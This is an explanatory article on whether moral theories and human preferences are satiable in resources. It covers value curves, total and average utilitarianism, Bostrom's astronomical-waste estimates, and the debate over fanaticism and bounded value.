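# Satiable and Insatiable Values: How Much Moral Theories and Human Preferences Gain from More Resources

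## What it means for a value to be satiable in resources

A value is satiable in resources if a small part of the available resources is enough to bring it close to its maximum. It is insatiable if additional resources still matter at every scale anyone could reach. Resources here are matter, energy, space and time that people can put to more than one use. Philosophers and people who study the long-term future apply the distinction to both ethical theories and ordinary human wants. The distinction makes an enormous practical difference when resources are very abundant, but little when they are scarce, because almost every value can still gain from more of them.

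Picture two groups who have to agree on what to do with all the matter that humans or their descendants could ever reach. One group wants a flourishing solar system: a large, free, happy and just society around our own sun (a "common-sense utopia"). The other wants as many happy lives as possible. They have about 20 billion galaxies to divide, with about 10²² stars in them, which is more than two galaxies for each person now alive. Our own solar system gives the first group nearly everything it cares about, and a whole extra galaxy adds next to nothing. For the second group one galaxy is a twenty-billionth of what it could have had, and the last galaxy is worth exactly as much as the first. (Leaving the solar system to the first group costs the second about one star in 10²², so there is room for a bargain.)

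The stock is limited because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal that leaves Earth today will never get beyond a certain sphere. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) calls everything inside this sphere the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. That is about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. These limits assume the standard cosmological model and will be different if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

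*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses the count of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. It is a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, on how good the future could be. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2016) gives a lower figure of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. Part of the gap may arise because Ord's sphere is what light can reach, while the lower figure assumes probes that travel at some fraction of the speed of light. The disagreement hardly matters for the solar-system group, but it changes the stakes for the happy-lives group by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

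### The value curve and its shapes

A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what is worth promoting. Its value curve, v(R), gives the most value that anyone could achieve with an amount of resources R, according to that hypothesis. Under any hypothesis, people could achieve less than v(R) by using the resources badly.

Value curves come in four basic shapes. In the table, R is the number of stars, each with the resources of one solar system, and the last column compares one galaxy with all 20 billion.

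| Shape | Example | Effect of doubling a large stock | Share of attainable value from one galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superlinear | v(R) = R² | Multiplies value by 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Linear | v(R) = R | Multiplies value by 2 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Diminishing, without a bound | v(R) = ln(1 + R) | Adds about 0.69 | About 53% |
| Bounded | v(R) = R/(R + k), with k = 0.1 | Halves the remaining shortfall | All but 2 parts in 10 trillion |

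Hardly anyone defends superlinear curves, so linear curves are the main insatiable case. MacAskill points out that someone with a superlinear curve would accept a high chance of extinction to settle space slightly faster.

Unbounded curves with diminishing returns differ widely in how much value they assign to additional resources. On the logarithmic curve in the table, a single galaxy provides more than half of all the value within reach, even though value has no ceiling. On a square-root curve, which is also concave and unbounded, the same galaxy provides only about 0.0007%. The rate at which returns diminish therefore determines whether a value behaves, over the range that matters, more like the solar-system group's or more like its rival's.

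The formula R/(R + k) is convenient for the satiable case because k, the saturation point, is the amount of resources that achieves half the maximum.

- At R = k, value is k/2k, or 50% of the maximum.
- At R = 10k, it is 10/11, or about 91%.
- At R = 1,000k, it is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

Suppose that the solar-system group gets halfway to its maximum with a tenth of the solar system's resources, so that k = 0.1. The whole solar system then takes it to 91%, and a hundred solar systems to 99.9%. Everything beyond that, which is practically the entire universe, competes for the last tenth of a percentage point. (Nothing hangs on this particular formula. Other bounded curves flatten faster or slower, but they share the ceiling.)

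### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can measure the goodness of a solar system directly, so figures like "91% of the maximum" are usually defined in this literature using expected utility theory. The numbers are derived from choices between a sure outcome and a gamble.

In MacAskill's version, extinction has a value of 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve has a value of 1. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which getting F for certain is as good as a gamble with a probability p of the best future and extinction otherwise.

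For the solar-system group, a guaranteed common-sense utopia has a value of about 0.91, so the group will turn down a gamble on the best future unless the chance of success is above about 91%. For the happy-lives group, the same utopia has a value of about 10⁻²². MacAskill compares this guaranteed utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. The gamble is roughly 10¹⁷ times better than the utopia on the happy-lives group's linear curve, but far worse on the solar-system group's satiable curve.

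In this framework, the curvature of a value curve and the attitude to risk are therefore the same thing. On a linear curve, a double-or-nothing bet on a stock of resources R is worth taking at any chance of winning above 50%. On the curve R/(R + k), the chance has to exceed v(R)/v(2R) = (2R + k)/(2R + 2k). This threshold is only 50.5% at R = k/100, where the curve is still nearly straight, but it rises to 75% at R = k and about 95% at R = 10k.

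The method works only for views that satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that odds cannot offset it;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves their ranking unchanged.

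Completeness is a demanding assumption, because some moral views leave pairs of outcomes unranked, and those views may have no such curve. The zero and the unit are also conventional, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a 0.9 on one hypothesis cannot be compared with a 0.9 on another without a further rule.

The framework fits awkwardly with people who think two happy planets are exactly twice as good as one, but who would still take one planet for certain over a 60% chance of two. If the scale comes from their preferences over gambles, their curve is concave, whatever they say about the planets. If they insist that goodness is linear, they rank prospects by something other than expected goodness, and the framework no longer describes them. MacAskill also allows a third position, on which the gamble is better but a moral rule forbids taking it. This is possible because the curve ranks outcomes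 and prospects, while a separate theory can govern what people may do.

### What satiability is not

Resources can have **diminishing practical usefulness** even if the value of what they produce doesn't diminish. A farm's tenth tractor does less work than its first, whatever one thinks about the value of the food. MacAskill notes that at familiar scales most goods have diminishing returns as means to some further end, but the value of that end can still increase linearly. At the largest scales the universe is roughly the same everywhere, so the second billion galaxies can do about what the first billion did, and any diminishing returns should come from the values themselves. Someone who wants an endlessly long digital life may be an exception. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) notes that physics limits how far anyone can convert extra resources into computations that run one after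 another, so this person could run into that limit while still caring as much about each added year as about the last.

Some people discount the future, giving less weight to later times. In an example from MacAskill, the discount is 2% a year from 2100 and the future lasts a million years, so the whole million years counts for about as much as 50 undiscounted ones. Distant galaxies take millions of years to reach, and because of that delay, a discounter will show as little interest in them as the solar-system group does. If the galaxies could be used this afternoon, a discounter with an otherwise linear value would want all of them.

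MacAskill calls a view "easygoing" if a wide range of likely futures are close to the best possible by its standards, and "fussy" if few are. Satiability helps to make a view easygoing, because scale can make up for waste. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000k of resources but uses only 1% of them well and leaves the rest idle. On the satiable curve, the 10k it uses well still gives it 91% of the maximum value. On a linear curve, it gets only 1% of the value it could have had. A satiable value can still be very demanding about things other than resources. The solar-system group may insist that its society be just, and extra galaxies would not make up for injustice.

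How much a person cares about a value doesn't determine whether it is satiable. Caring more or less multiplies the curve by a constant, so R/(R + k) reaches half its maximum at R = k whether it is multiplied by a thousand or by a thousandth. A parent's intense concern for a child's safety may well be satiable, while a faint interest in the number of happy lives in the universe may be linear.

Bostrom and colleagues give a good example of why a value's weight should be distinguished from its shape. A planner cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat, and a little about farm animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming. As the economy grows, even the small concern for animals eventually becomes enough for the planner to ban it. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never do so. In a rich enough world, the difference between caring a little and caring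 a lot can therefore shrink almost to nothing, while the difference between caring a little and not caring at all stays as large as ever. This holds for concerns that a society can meet with few of its resources, but not for linear values.

### Satiable at one scale and not at another

Whether a value is satiable depends on how its saturation point compares with the resources in question. On the solar-system group's curve, a village's resources come to perhaps a billionth of k. At that scale v(R) is almost exactly R/k, and doubling the resources doubles the value to within about one part in a billion, so the value is effectively linear over the range a village can command. At the scale of a galaxy, the same curve is nearly flat, and more resources add almost no value.

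Villagers from both groups would be about equally keen to dig a second well. We can therefore infer little from everyday choices about which curve someone has at cosmic scale, and intuitions that people formed in villages and cities may not apply at that scale.

A value that is unaffordable today can become easy to satisfy as resources grow. Bostrom and colleagues imagine guaranteeing everyone an income of $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that would cost about $300 trillion a year, nearly four times the $81 trillion that the world produced in 2017. If annual output grew to about $6 quadrillion, roughly six doublings, the same guarantee would cost 5% of it.

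Conversely, a bounded value need not be satiable. If it saturated at 10²⁵ stars, all 10²² reachable stars would bring it to only 0.1% of its maximum, and it would rise almost linearly over that range. MacAskill relies on this when discussing theories that cap the value of the universe as a whole. Humanity's part may be so small that the cap makes no difference to what we should do.

### The term "resource-satiable"

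In political philosophy, Joseph Raz had earlier used "satiable" to describe principles whose demands people can meet in full. The term "resource-satiable" appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of why rival projects to build a superintelligent machine might do better to collaborate and share the gains. Bostrom argues that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so self-interest favours a deal in which everyone gets a share. He adds that this argument assumes preferences are resource-satiable. In a note, he suggests that returns diminish at far smaller scales too, since most people would rather have a billionth of the Earth's resources than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the planet.

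The idea predates the book. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggested that developers who cannot make AI systems robustly safe might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands can be met with few resources.

Bostrom claims only that ordinary selfish preferences appear "relatively" resource-satiable, and he gives two qualifications. First, many people care about rank, and no amount of resources can put everyone at the top. Second, future technology may let people buy new things. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* gives the example of using resources to buy more time, whereas today they buy entertainments that their owner has no time to enjoy. Returns might then diminish less than they do now.

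In the later paper, Bostrom and colleagues extend the term from preferences to values in general, including ethical ideals and aesthetic projects. They call for "epsilon-magnanimity": a very rich future should give at least a small share of its resources to resource-satiable values that have some support and that lose out only because of the resources they would use. They argue that, for an extremely rich state, going from giving 0% to giving 0.1% could matter far more than going from 0.1% to 10%. This reasoning applies to values that a small share can nearly fulfil. Bostrom had already identified the main exception in his book, namely ethical theories that add up the good across everyone who exists. A billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many happy lives as one galaxy, so a utilitarian values them a billion times as much.

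## Total utilitarianism and other theories that value resources linearly

Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for whoever lives it. On this total view, a galaxy is valuable only for the welfare it makes possible. A thousand people who already have everything they want might gain very little from an extra galaxy, but it matters to a total utilitarian because it can support extra people.

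### From a sum of welfare to a straight line

The derivation has four steps.

1. Add up welfare. The value of an outcome is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it.
2. Divide the outcome into regions. The sum for the whole is the sum for one region plus the sum for the next, and so on, so each region contributes the same amount whatever exists in the others. This is separability.
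3. Compare the regions. At large enough scales, regions with equal resources can support the same number of people at the same level of welfare. Call the most welfare that one region can hold b.
4. Count the regions. The most value that anyone can get from m regions is m × b, so doubling the resources doubles the attainable value.

Separability is the main reason these theories value resources linearly. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that linear views, and only linear views, are separable in resources at large scales. If regions are alike and contribute independently, then v(R + S) = v(R) + v(S) for any two amounts of resources, and the only rising curve with this property is a straight line through zero. The solar-system group's curve does not have this property. With k = 0.1, the first solar system is worth 0.91, but an identical second one is worth only 0.04 because the first exists.

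Step 3 is an empirical claim, and only roughly true. Ten billion people who specialise and trade produce more than they would if each lived in isolation, so returns can increase with scale for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these gains run out at the largest scales. That seems reasonable, since galaxies millions of light years apart could hardly trade goods with each other.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) gives an example of how adding enough people can outweigh raising the welfare of those who already exist. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Raising everyone to 2 adds 10 billion units, while creating n new people with a welfare of 1.5 adds 1.5n. On the total view, creating the new people is better once n is above about 6.7 billion. If n is 10 trillion, creating them is 1,500 times as great an improvement as doubling the welfare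 of everyone alive.

The shape of the value curve depends on attitudes to risk as well as on how welfare is added up. Suppose a cautious person maximises the expected value of ln(1 + N), where N is the number of happy planets, and must choose between adding one happy planet for certain and a 60% chance of adding two. If there are no other happy planets, this person prefers the certain planet (an expected gain of 0.69 against 0.66), but if 100 happy planets already exist somewhere out of reach, the same person prefers the gamble (0.0118 against 0.0099). The choice violates separability because it depends on planets that the person cannot affect. A linear curve therefore requires separability for gambles as well as for outcomes. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson use "risk-neutral totalism" for a position that adds up welfare and ranks gambles by the expected total.

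Critics of the linear conclusion reject different premises.

| Premise | Who rejects it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra happy lives make an outcome better | Person-affecting theorists | An outcome is better only if it is better for particular people |
| Regions contribute independently | Averagists, many egalitarians, people who value variety, people who put a ceiling on value | What a life adds depends on which other lives exist |
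| Gambles rank by their expected total | People who think the view fanatical | It would stake a very good future on a tiny chance of a vast one |
| Each region can yield the same amount of value | People who expect utilitarians to seek infinite value or distant bargains | The best prospects come first |

### Arguments for separability

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. On the average view, the child's life improves the world only if it is better than the average life. That average includes past lives, so the couple would need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit later added the example of the Egyptians.

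One possible repair is to average only among people born at about the same time and then add up the generations' averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that the same problem then arises with contemporaries who are far away. A parent in ancient Mesoamerica had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians, who lived at the same time but across an ocean that neither people could cross. Parents today also have no reason to consider people in galaxies too distant for messages to arrive within a human lifetime. Step 2 needs this intuition about distant galaxies.

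Tarsney and colleagues think that some people can share these intuitions without accepting full separability. Some egalitarians object to inequality only between people who stand in some relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. They can say that a child's neighbours matter to the decision but the Egyptians don't. At cosmic scale, their view still departs little from linearity in resources. Few such relationships would reach from one galaxy to another, so these egalitarians could still count galaxies separately.

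Full separability, between every pair of individuals, has stronger consequences. Tarsney and colleagues cite a result that combines it with four other conditions:

- anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which life;
- completeness: any two populations can be ranked;
- Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some and worse for none, it is better;
- continuity: tiny changes in welfare do not make the ranking jump.

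To satisfy all five, a theory must give each life a value that depends on its own welfare and then add up these values. The total view satisfies all five.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also argues for total utilitarianism, starting from choices under risk. It opens with a choice that affects only one person, Bob. Suppose that two states of the world are equally likely. Whatever we choose, Ann exists with a welfare of 1 in the first state and doesn't exist in the second. One option gives Bob 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and the other gives him 9 and 1. The second option is better for Bob, since an even chance of 1 or 9 is better than an even chance of 1 or 7. It also has the higher expected total, 5.5 against 4.5. But its expected average is lower, 3 against 4, so an averagist would choose the option that is worse for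 Bob because Ann exists in the first state. The paper's principle about individuals covers only people who are certain to exist, so the argument doesn't require comparing a life with not existing. This makes it harder to dismiss for anyone who finds such comparisons meaningless.

### What a second of delay costs

If value rises linearly with resources, every star that burns without supporting anyone is a loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, under two assumptions about who would live there.

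| | Digital minds | Biological humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Computing power per star | 10⁴² operations a second | – |
| Computing power per mind | 10¹⁷ operations a second | – |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | Over 10¹³ |

The last row follows from the one above it. If each life lasts about a century, or 3 × 10⁹ seconds, a standing population of 10²³ means that about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives are lost for every second settlement is delayed. The figure for computing power assumes that engineers could turn a planet's mass of matter around each star into a computer using molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has yet built. Bostrom set aside a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost energy.

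The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ before rounding, mostly for philosophical reasons. If computer simulations of people have no experiences, the lives in the digital column are worth nothing on a theory that counts experiences. Bostrom argues that even the lower figure, more than ten trillion lives a second, is enormous.

Bostrom concludes that even for a total utilitarian, safety matters far more than advancing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might bring space settlement forward by years or decades. Cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion. This comparison is much more reliable than the estimates of lives because it doesn't depend on the number of people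 per star. That number multiplies both the benefit of lower risk and the loss from delay, so it cancels out, whether the people are biological humans or digital minds.

Bostrom chose the supercluster, which has about a billionth of the 10²² stars within reach, partly because other civilisations are more likely to settle parts of a larger region first. Under a linear theory, our settling a galaxy first adds nothing to the total if another civilisation would otherwise have filled it with equally happy lives.

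### The best use of each star

Separability also implies that, under linear theories, the best possible future consists of the arrangement of resources that yields the most value per unit, repeated everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, barring exact ties, there must be only one such arrangement. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

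For hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, the best arrangement is "hedonium". According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced this word in a 2012 essay, together with "dolorium" for the arrangement that produces the most pain. On other theories the repeated unit could be far larger. If friendship and political life are part of what makes a life good, the unit has to be at least as big as a society. (Someone who thinks that the billionth copy of the unit adds less than the first is rejecting separability.)

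On these theories, the share of attainable value that a civilisation secures is the product of two fractions: the share of all resources that it uses, and the value it gets from them as a share of the most they could yield. A society that fills one galaxy and uses every star as well as possible secures about one 20-billionth of the attainable value. A civilisation that settles half of all the galaxies, puts half of its resources to the best use and gets 1% as much value from the rest secures about 25%.

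MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the second fraction to be small in most futures. They think value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all others. Wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes follow distributions like this. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

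This evidence is thin. The survey compares memories within single human lives, and we can infer little from city sizes about how much happiness a star can support. A factor of two would also leave an ordinary happy universe with half of the attainable value. A stronger consideration is that human brains are much alike, while future technology could probably build a vast variety of other minds, so the best experiences may be far better than any that people have had. Separability implies that there is a best arrangement. How much better it is than an ordinary good society is an open empirical question, and under a linear theory the answer matters as much as the number of galaxies.

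### Linear theories that are not about pleasure

The derivation does not assume that welfare consists of pleasure. Bostrom notes that the argument works just as well for a richer conception of welfare that includes meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. The moral theory must not discount the future or count one person's welfare for less because many others are also happy.

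Perfectionists, who care about human excellence for its own sake, value resources linearly if they add up every achievement, because twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many poets and mathematicians. But a perfectionist who cares only about the first proof of each theorem would gain less and less from new galaxies, since mathematicians elsewhere would already have proved most of the theorems worth proving.

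Critical-level views are linear too. They subtract a constant c from each person's welfare before adding up, so that a life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, compares one life at welfare 5 with three lives at welfare 2. Suppose that a planet could support either 10 billion people at 5 or 30 billion at 2:

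| | 10 billion people at welfare 5 | 30 billion people at welfare 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total view (c = 0) | 50 billion | 60 billion |
| Critical level of 4 | 10 billion | −60 billion |

The two views would fill the planet differently, but each would value a second planet as much as the first. The critical level changes the slope of the line and leaves it straight. (If no attainable life were above the critical level, the best policy would be to create nobody, and the curve would be flat at zero.)

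Thornley also discusses critical-range views, which use a range of critical levels and rank one population above another only if it is better at every level. With a range from 0 to 4, neither way of filling the planet is better than the other. But two planets of people at welfare 5 are still better than one, because 5 is above every level in the range.

Prioritarians give more weight to a gain in welfare the worse off the person is, so each further gain to the same person adds less value. Tarsney and Thomas still count the view as additive, because each life contributes independently to the total. Suppose a life with welfare w adds √w. Raising one person's welfare from 4 to 16 increases the total from 2 to 4, and so does creating a second person with welfare 4. Total value can therefore grow linearly with resources, even though gains within each life add less and less, as long as more resources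 mean more people.

A theory can be approximately linear at the largest scales even if it isn't linear at smaller ones. Bostrom allows for a theory on which diversity is one part of the good and may grow more slowly as the population increases. Suppose that the value of R stars is v(R) = ln(1 + R) + R/1,000,000. For a single star, the logarithmic part is about 700,000 times as large as the linear part. For 10²² stars, the logarithmic part is about 51 and the linear part is 10¹⁶.

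Theories that count suffering without limit are linear on the negative side. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that no dystopia is the worst possible, because a large enough version of it would be twice as bad. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, therefore considers each additional galaxy of suffering as bad as the first. An empty galaxy already contains no suffering, so a negative utilitarian gains from controlling it only by keeping it away from people who would fill it with suffering. Each galaxy kept from them is worth the same, however many are already safe.

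Shulman argued in his essay that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Simon Knutsson replied that, even if this is true of perfect hardware, hardware for pain could take fewer resources or be easier to make. Then even a hedonist who weighs pleasure and pain equally would have more to lose if the wrong people controlled a galaxy than to gain if the right people did.

### Diminishing returns for a total utilitarian

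Would total utilitarians who controlled 20 billion galaxies really fill them with happy lives? MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three other projects that might look better to them:

- trying to create an infinite amount of value;
- "acausal trade" with civilisations too far away to contact, in which each side works out what the other wants and provides some of it, expecting the other to reason the same way;
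- bargaining with whoever is running our world as a computer simulation, if anyone is.

In each case the utilitarians would start with the most promising prospects and move on to worse ones, so each extra galaxy would add less value.

The returns to seeking infinite value would diminish even if all the prospects were equally good. Suppose each galaxy gives an independent 1% chance of success. With n galaxies, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 50% for 69 galaxies, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. If all that matters is whether infinite value comes about, this curve is satiable, with a saturation point of 69 galaxies.

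*Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that a superintelligent successor to humanity could spend some of this universe's resources on looking for much larger universes that it could influence. If we live in a simulation, the simulators might let us out, for instance because they are altruistic or want someone to talk to. A total utilitarian might gain far more this way than by settling every star in this universe.

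MacAskill and Moorhouse have two replies. One is that a civilisation would still have to optimise for something very specific and unusual to reach such a future. This supports their claim that great futures are hard to reach, but it doesn't make the curve linear. Utilitarians who need 1,000 galaxies for near-certain success can be extremely demanding about how those galaxies are used and still gain almost nothing from the other 20 billion.

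Their other reply is that, on some ways of representing infinite value, one infinite amount can be larger than another, and a utilitarian would want as much as possible. Two sources of infinite value would then be worth twice as much as one, and value would again be linear in resources. This depends on a theory of infinite value that goes beyond ordinary addition. Under ordinary addition, if infinitely many happy lives already exist, adding another galaxy of them doesn't change the total. Tarsney and Thomas consider only finite populations, and Bostrom explicitly sets the infinite case aside.

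Trade with distant civilisations may not have diminishing returns either. *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 blog post, argues that agents with linear values should fill their own universe with what it is best suited to make, and rely on agents elsewhere to do the same. If our universe is a small supplier in a vast market, its last galaxy should earn about as much credit as its first, just as a small farm gets the same price for its last sack of wheat as for its first.

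Commenters on the post doubted that such trade is possible. One argued that what other universes do is fixed from our point of view, so giving up what we want here can only make us worse off. The author replied that other civilisations could use simulations to predict whether we cooperate and treat our values accordingly. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate.

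Even if returns diminish, total utilitarians might not be any easier to satisfy. If 1,000 galaxies were already devoted to trying to produce infinite value, one more would raise the chance of success by less than one in a million. But a utilitarian who ranks gambles by their expected total would prefer that increase to any finite number of happy lives, and so would still be unwilling to give up a single galaxy.

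## Average, variable-value and bounded theories

An average utilitarian ranks outcomes by how well lives go on average, regardless of how many people there are, so an extra galaxy of happy people is worth having only if they are happier than the average person elsewhere. Other theories either let each extra person add less value than the last (variable-value theories) or limit the total value of the world (bounded theories). Whether any of these theories is satiable depends largely on how much life exists beyond our reach, even though they all give up separability and so might be expected to be satiable.

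### Average welfare and variable value

In the earlier example, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. A total utilitarian would rather add people at 1.5 than raise everyone to 2, if enough people could be added. An average utilitarian would always choose to raise everyone to 2, because adding people at 1.5 cannot raise the average above 1.5.

Thomas Hurka proposed variable-value views as a compromise in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng also discussed them in 1989. On these views, a larger population is better, but each extra person adds less value than the one before. In the simplest version, as Tarsney and Thomas set it out, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by g(n), a function of its size that rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling. For example, if g(n) = 100n/(n + 100), with n in billions, the ceiling is 100, and a population of 100 billion reaches half of it.

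| Outcome | Total (billions) | Average | Variable value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion people at 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| The same people at 2 | 20 | 2 | 18.2 |
| 10 billion more people at 1.5 | 25 | 1.25 | 20.8 |
| 100 billion more at 1.5 | 160 | 1.45 | 76.2 |
| 10 trillion more at 1.5 | 15,010 | 1.4995 | 148.5 |
| 1 quadrillion more at 1.5 | 1,500,010 | 1.499995 | 149.98 |

Like the total view, the variable-value view at first ranks adding 10 billion people above doubling everyone's welfare. By the bottom of the table it behaves like the average view, because a hundredfold increase in the number of new people raises the value it assigns by only 1%.

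If nobody else existed, both theories would need few resources for numbers alone. Averagists who could design the entire population might settle for one person with the best possible life. On the variable-value view, ten stars with 10 billion people each would reach half of the ceiling on g. But neither theory puts a ceiling on how good a life can be. If a mind the size of a galaxy could be a billion times happier than one the size of a planet, an averagist would want the galaxy. (These views discount extra lives whatever they are like, whereas the Saturation View discounts only those that resemble other lives.)

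### The case for a ceiling

The most direct way to make value satiable is to cap it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes "bounded total utilitarianism", which adds up everyone's welfare and applies a rising function f with a fixed upper limit to the total: V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ). The solar-system group's curve, R/(R + k), is one such function.

A ceiling of this kind differs from a physical limit. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that known physics allows only a finite amount of value. A total utilitarian with 10²² stars faces a finite maximum, but gets only half of it from half the stars.

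The usual reason for wanting a ceiling is to avoid fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of something vast to a certain and very great good. Two premises lead to it:

- one prospect is better than another if its expected value is higher;
- value has no ceiling, so for any good outcome there is another that is as many times better as you like.

The second premise implies that, for any guaranteed good, some outcome is more than a trillion times as good. The first premise then implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of that outcome is better than the guaranteed good. The same reasoning applies to any other probability, however small. A ceiling on value makes the second premise false, which is why the solar-system group could turn down a small chance of the best future.

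Unlimited value also causes trouble in the St Petersburg game. A player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. The game is therefore better than any prize it could pay out. Someone with a ticket for one game would swap the result, whatever it was, for a ticket to a second game, even though the two tickets were equally good beforehand. If value has a ceiling, the game can be worth the same as a finite prize. For example, if x units are valued at x/(x + 10), the game is worth about as much as 4.3 units for certain.

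### The devil's offer, and the price of refusing it

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the ticket's chance of working by only 0.1%, first to 0.999, then to 0.999², and so on. You accept 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

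Any theory must do one of three things. It can rank every swap as an improvement, and so rank the last ticket above the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It can imply that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability, which they call timidity. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The example uses years of life, but the argument works as well for lives saved or happy planets.

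Recklessness brings back the St Petersburg problem even for people who reject expected value theory. Under a reckless theory, every prize has a bigger one that is better even at half the odds, and a series of such prizes can be combined into a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes. Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If they would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a larger finite one, they should also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one.

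A ceiling on value makes a theory timid, and Beckstead and Thomas give several cases against timidity. In one, a machine has a 10% chance of running, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000, except that in 1% of runs it malfunctions and saves 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the number saved in a normal run by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and saves nobody if it malfunctions. A timid theory implies that, in some case like this, the final machine is no better than the original, despite a thousand apparent improvements.

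Timidity also shows up in bets with ordinary odds. Suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to the ceiling for one life.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | An hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | An hour and one second of misery |

The extra 10⁸⁰ years are worth almost nothing this close to the ceiling, so the theory picks A to avoid one second of misery.

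One way to refuse the devil without putting a ceiling on value is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this requires a threshold, and that the theory gives odd rankings near it. The theory will not favor creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold over creating one good life with a probability just above it.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) is a more radical reply to their paper. It treats decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when it gives bad results, just as humans did without it for most of their history. This avoids the trilemma but gives up the usual way of measuring value. If the numbers on a value curve come from choices between gambles, someone who stops applying the theory to enormous stakes has no curve at that scale, satiable or insatiable.

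Beckstead and Thomas do not say which view is right. They allow that intuitions against recklessness may be unreliable, since nobody can really picture payoffs this large. Even if those intuitions are reliable, the argument supports only the claim that value has some ceiling, which could be too high to make value satiable in the resources within reach. The case for a low ceiling rests on a separate intuition, that a common-sense utopia would already have most of the value of the best possible future.

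### Why a large background straightens the curve

Suppose that N people exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of c, and that we add n people with a welfare of w. The average rises by

(w − c) × n/(n + N).

This is the satiable curve R/(R + k), with the number of new people, n, in place of R and the size of the background population, N, in place of k. The average view reaches half its maximum gain when n equals N. While n is much smaller than N, the rise is almost exactly n(w − c)/N, which is linear in n.

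Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result. As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view whose critical level is c, the average welfare of the background. Variable-value views converge to the same view, because with enough people in the background, g is already close to its upper bound and new people affect the total value only by changing the average.

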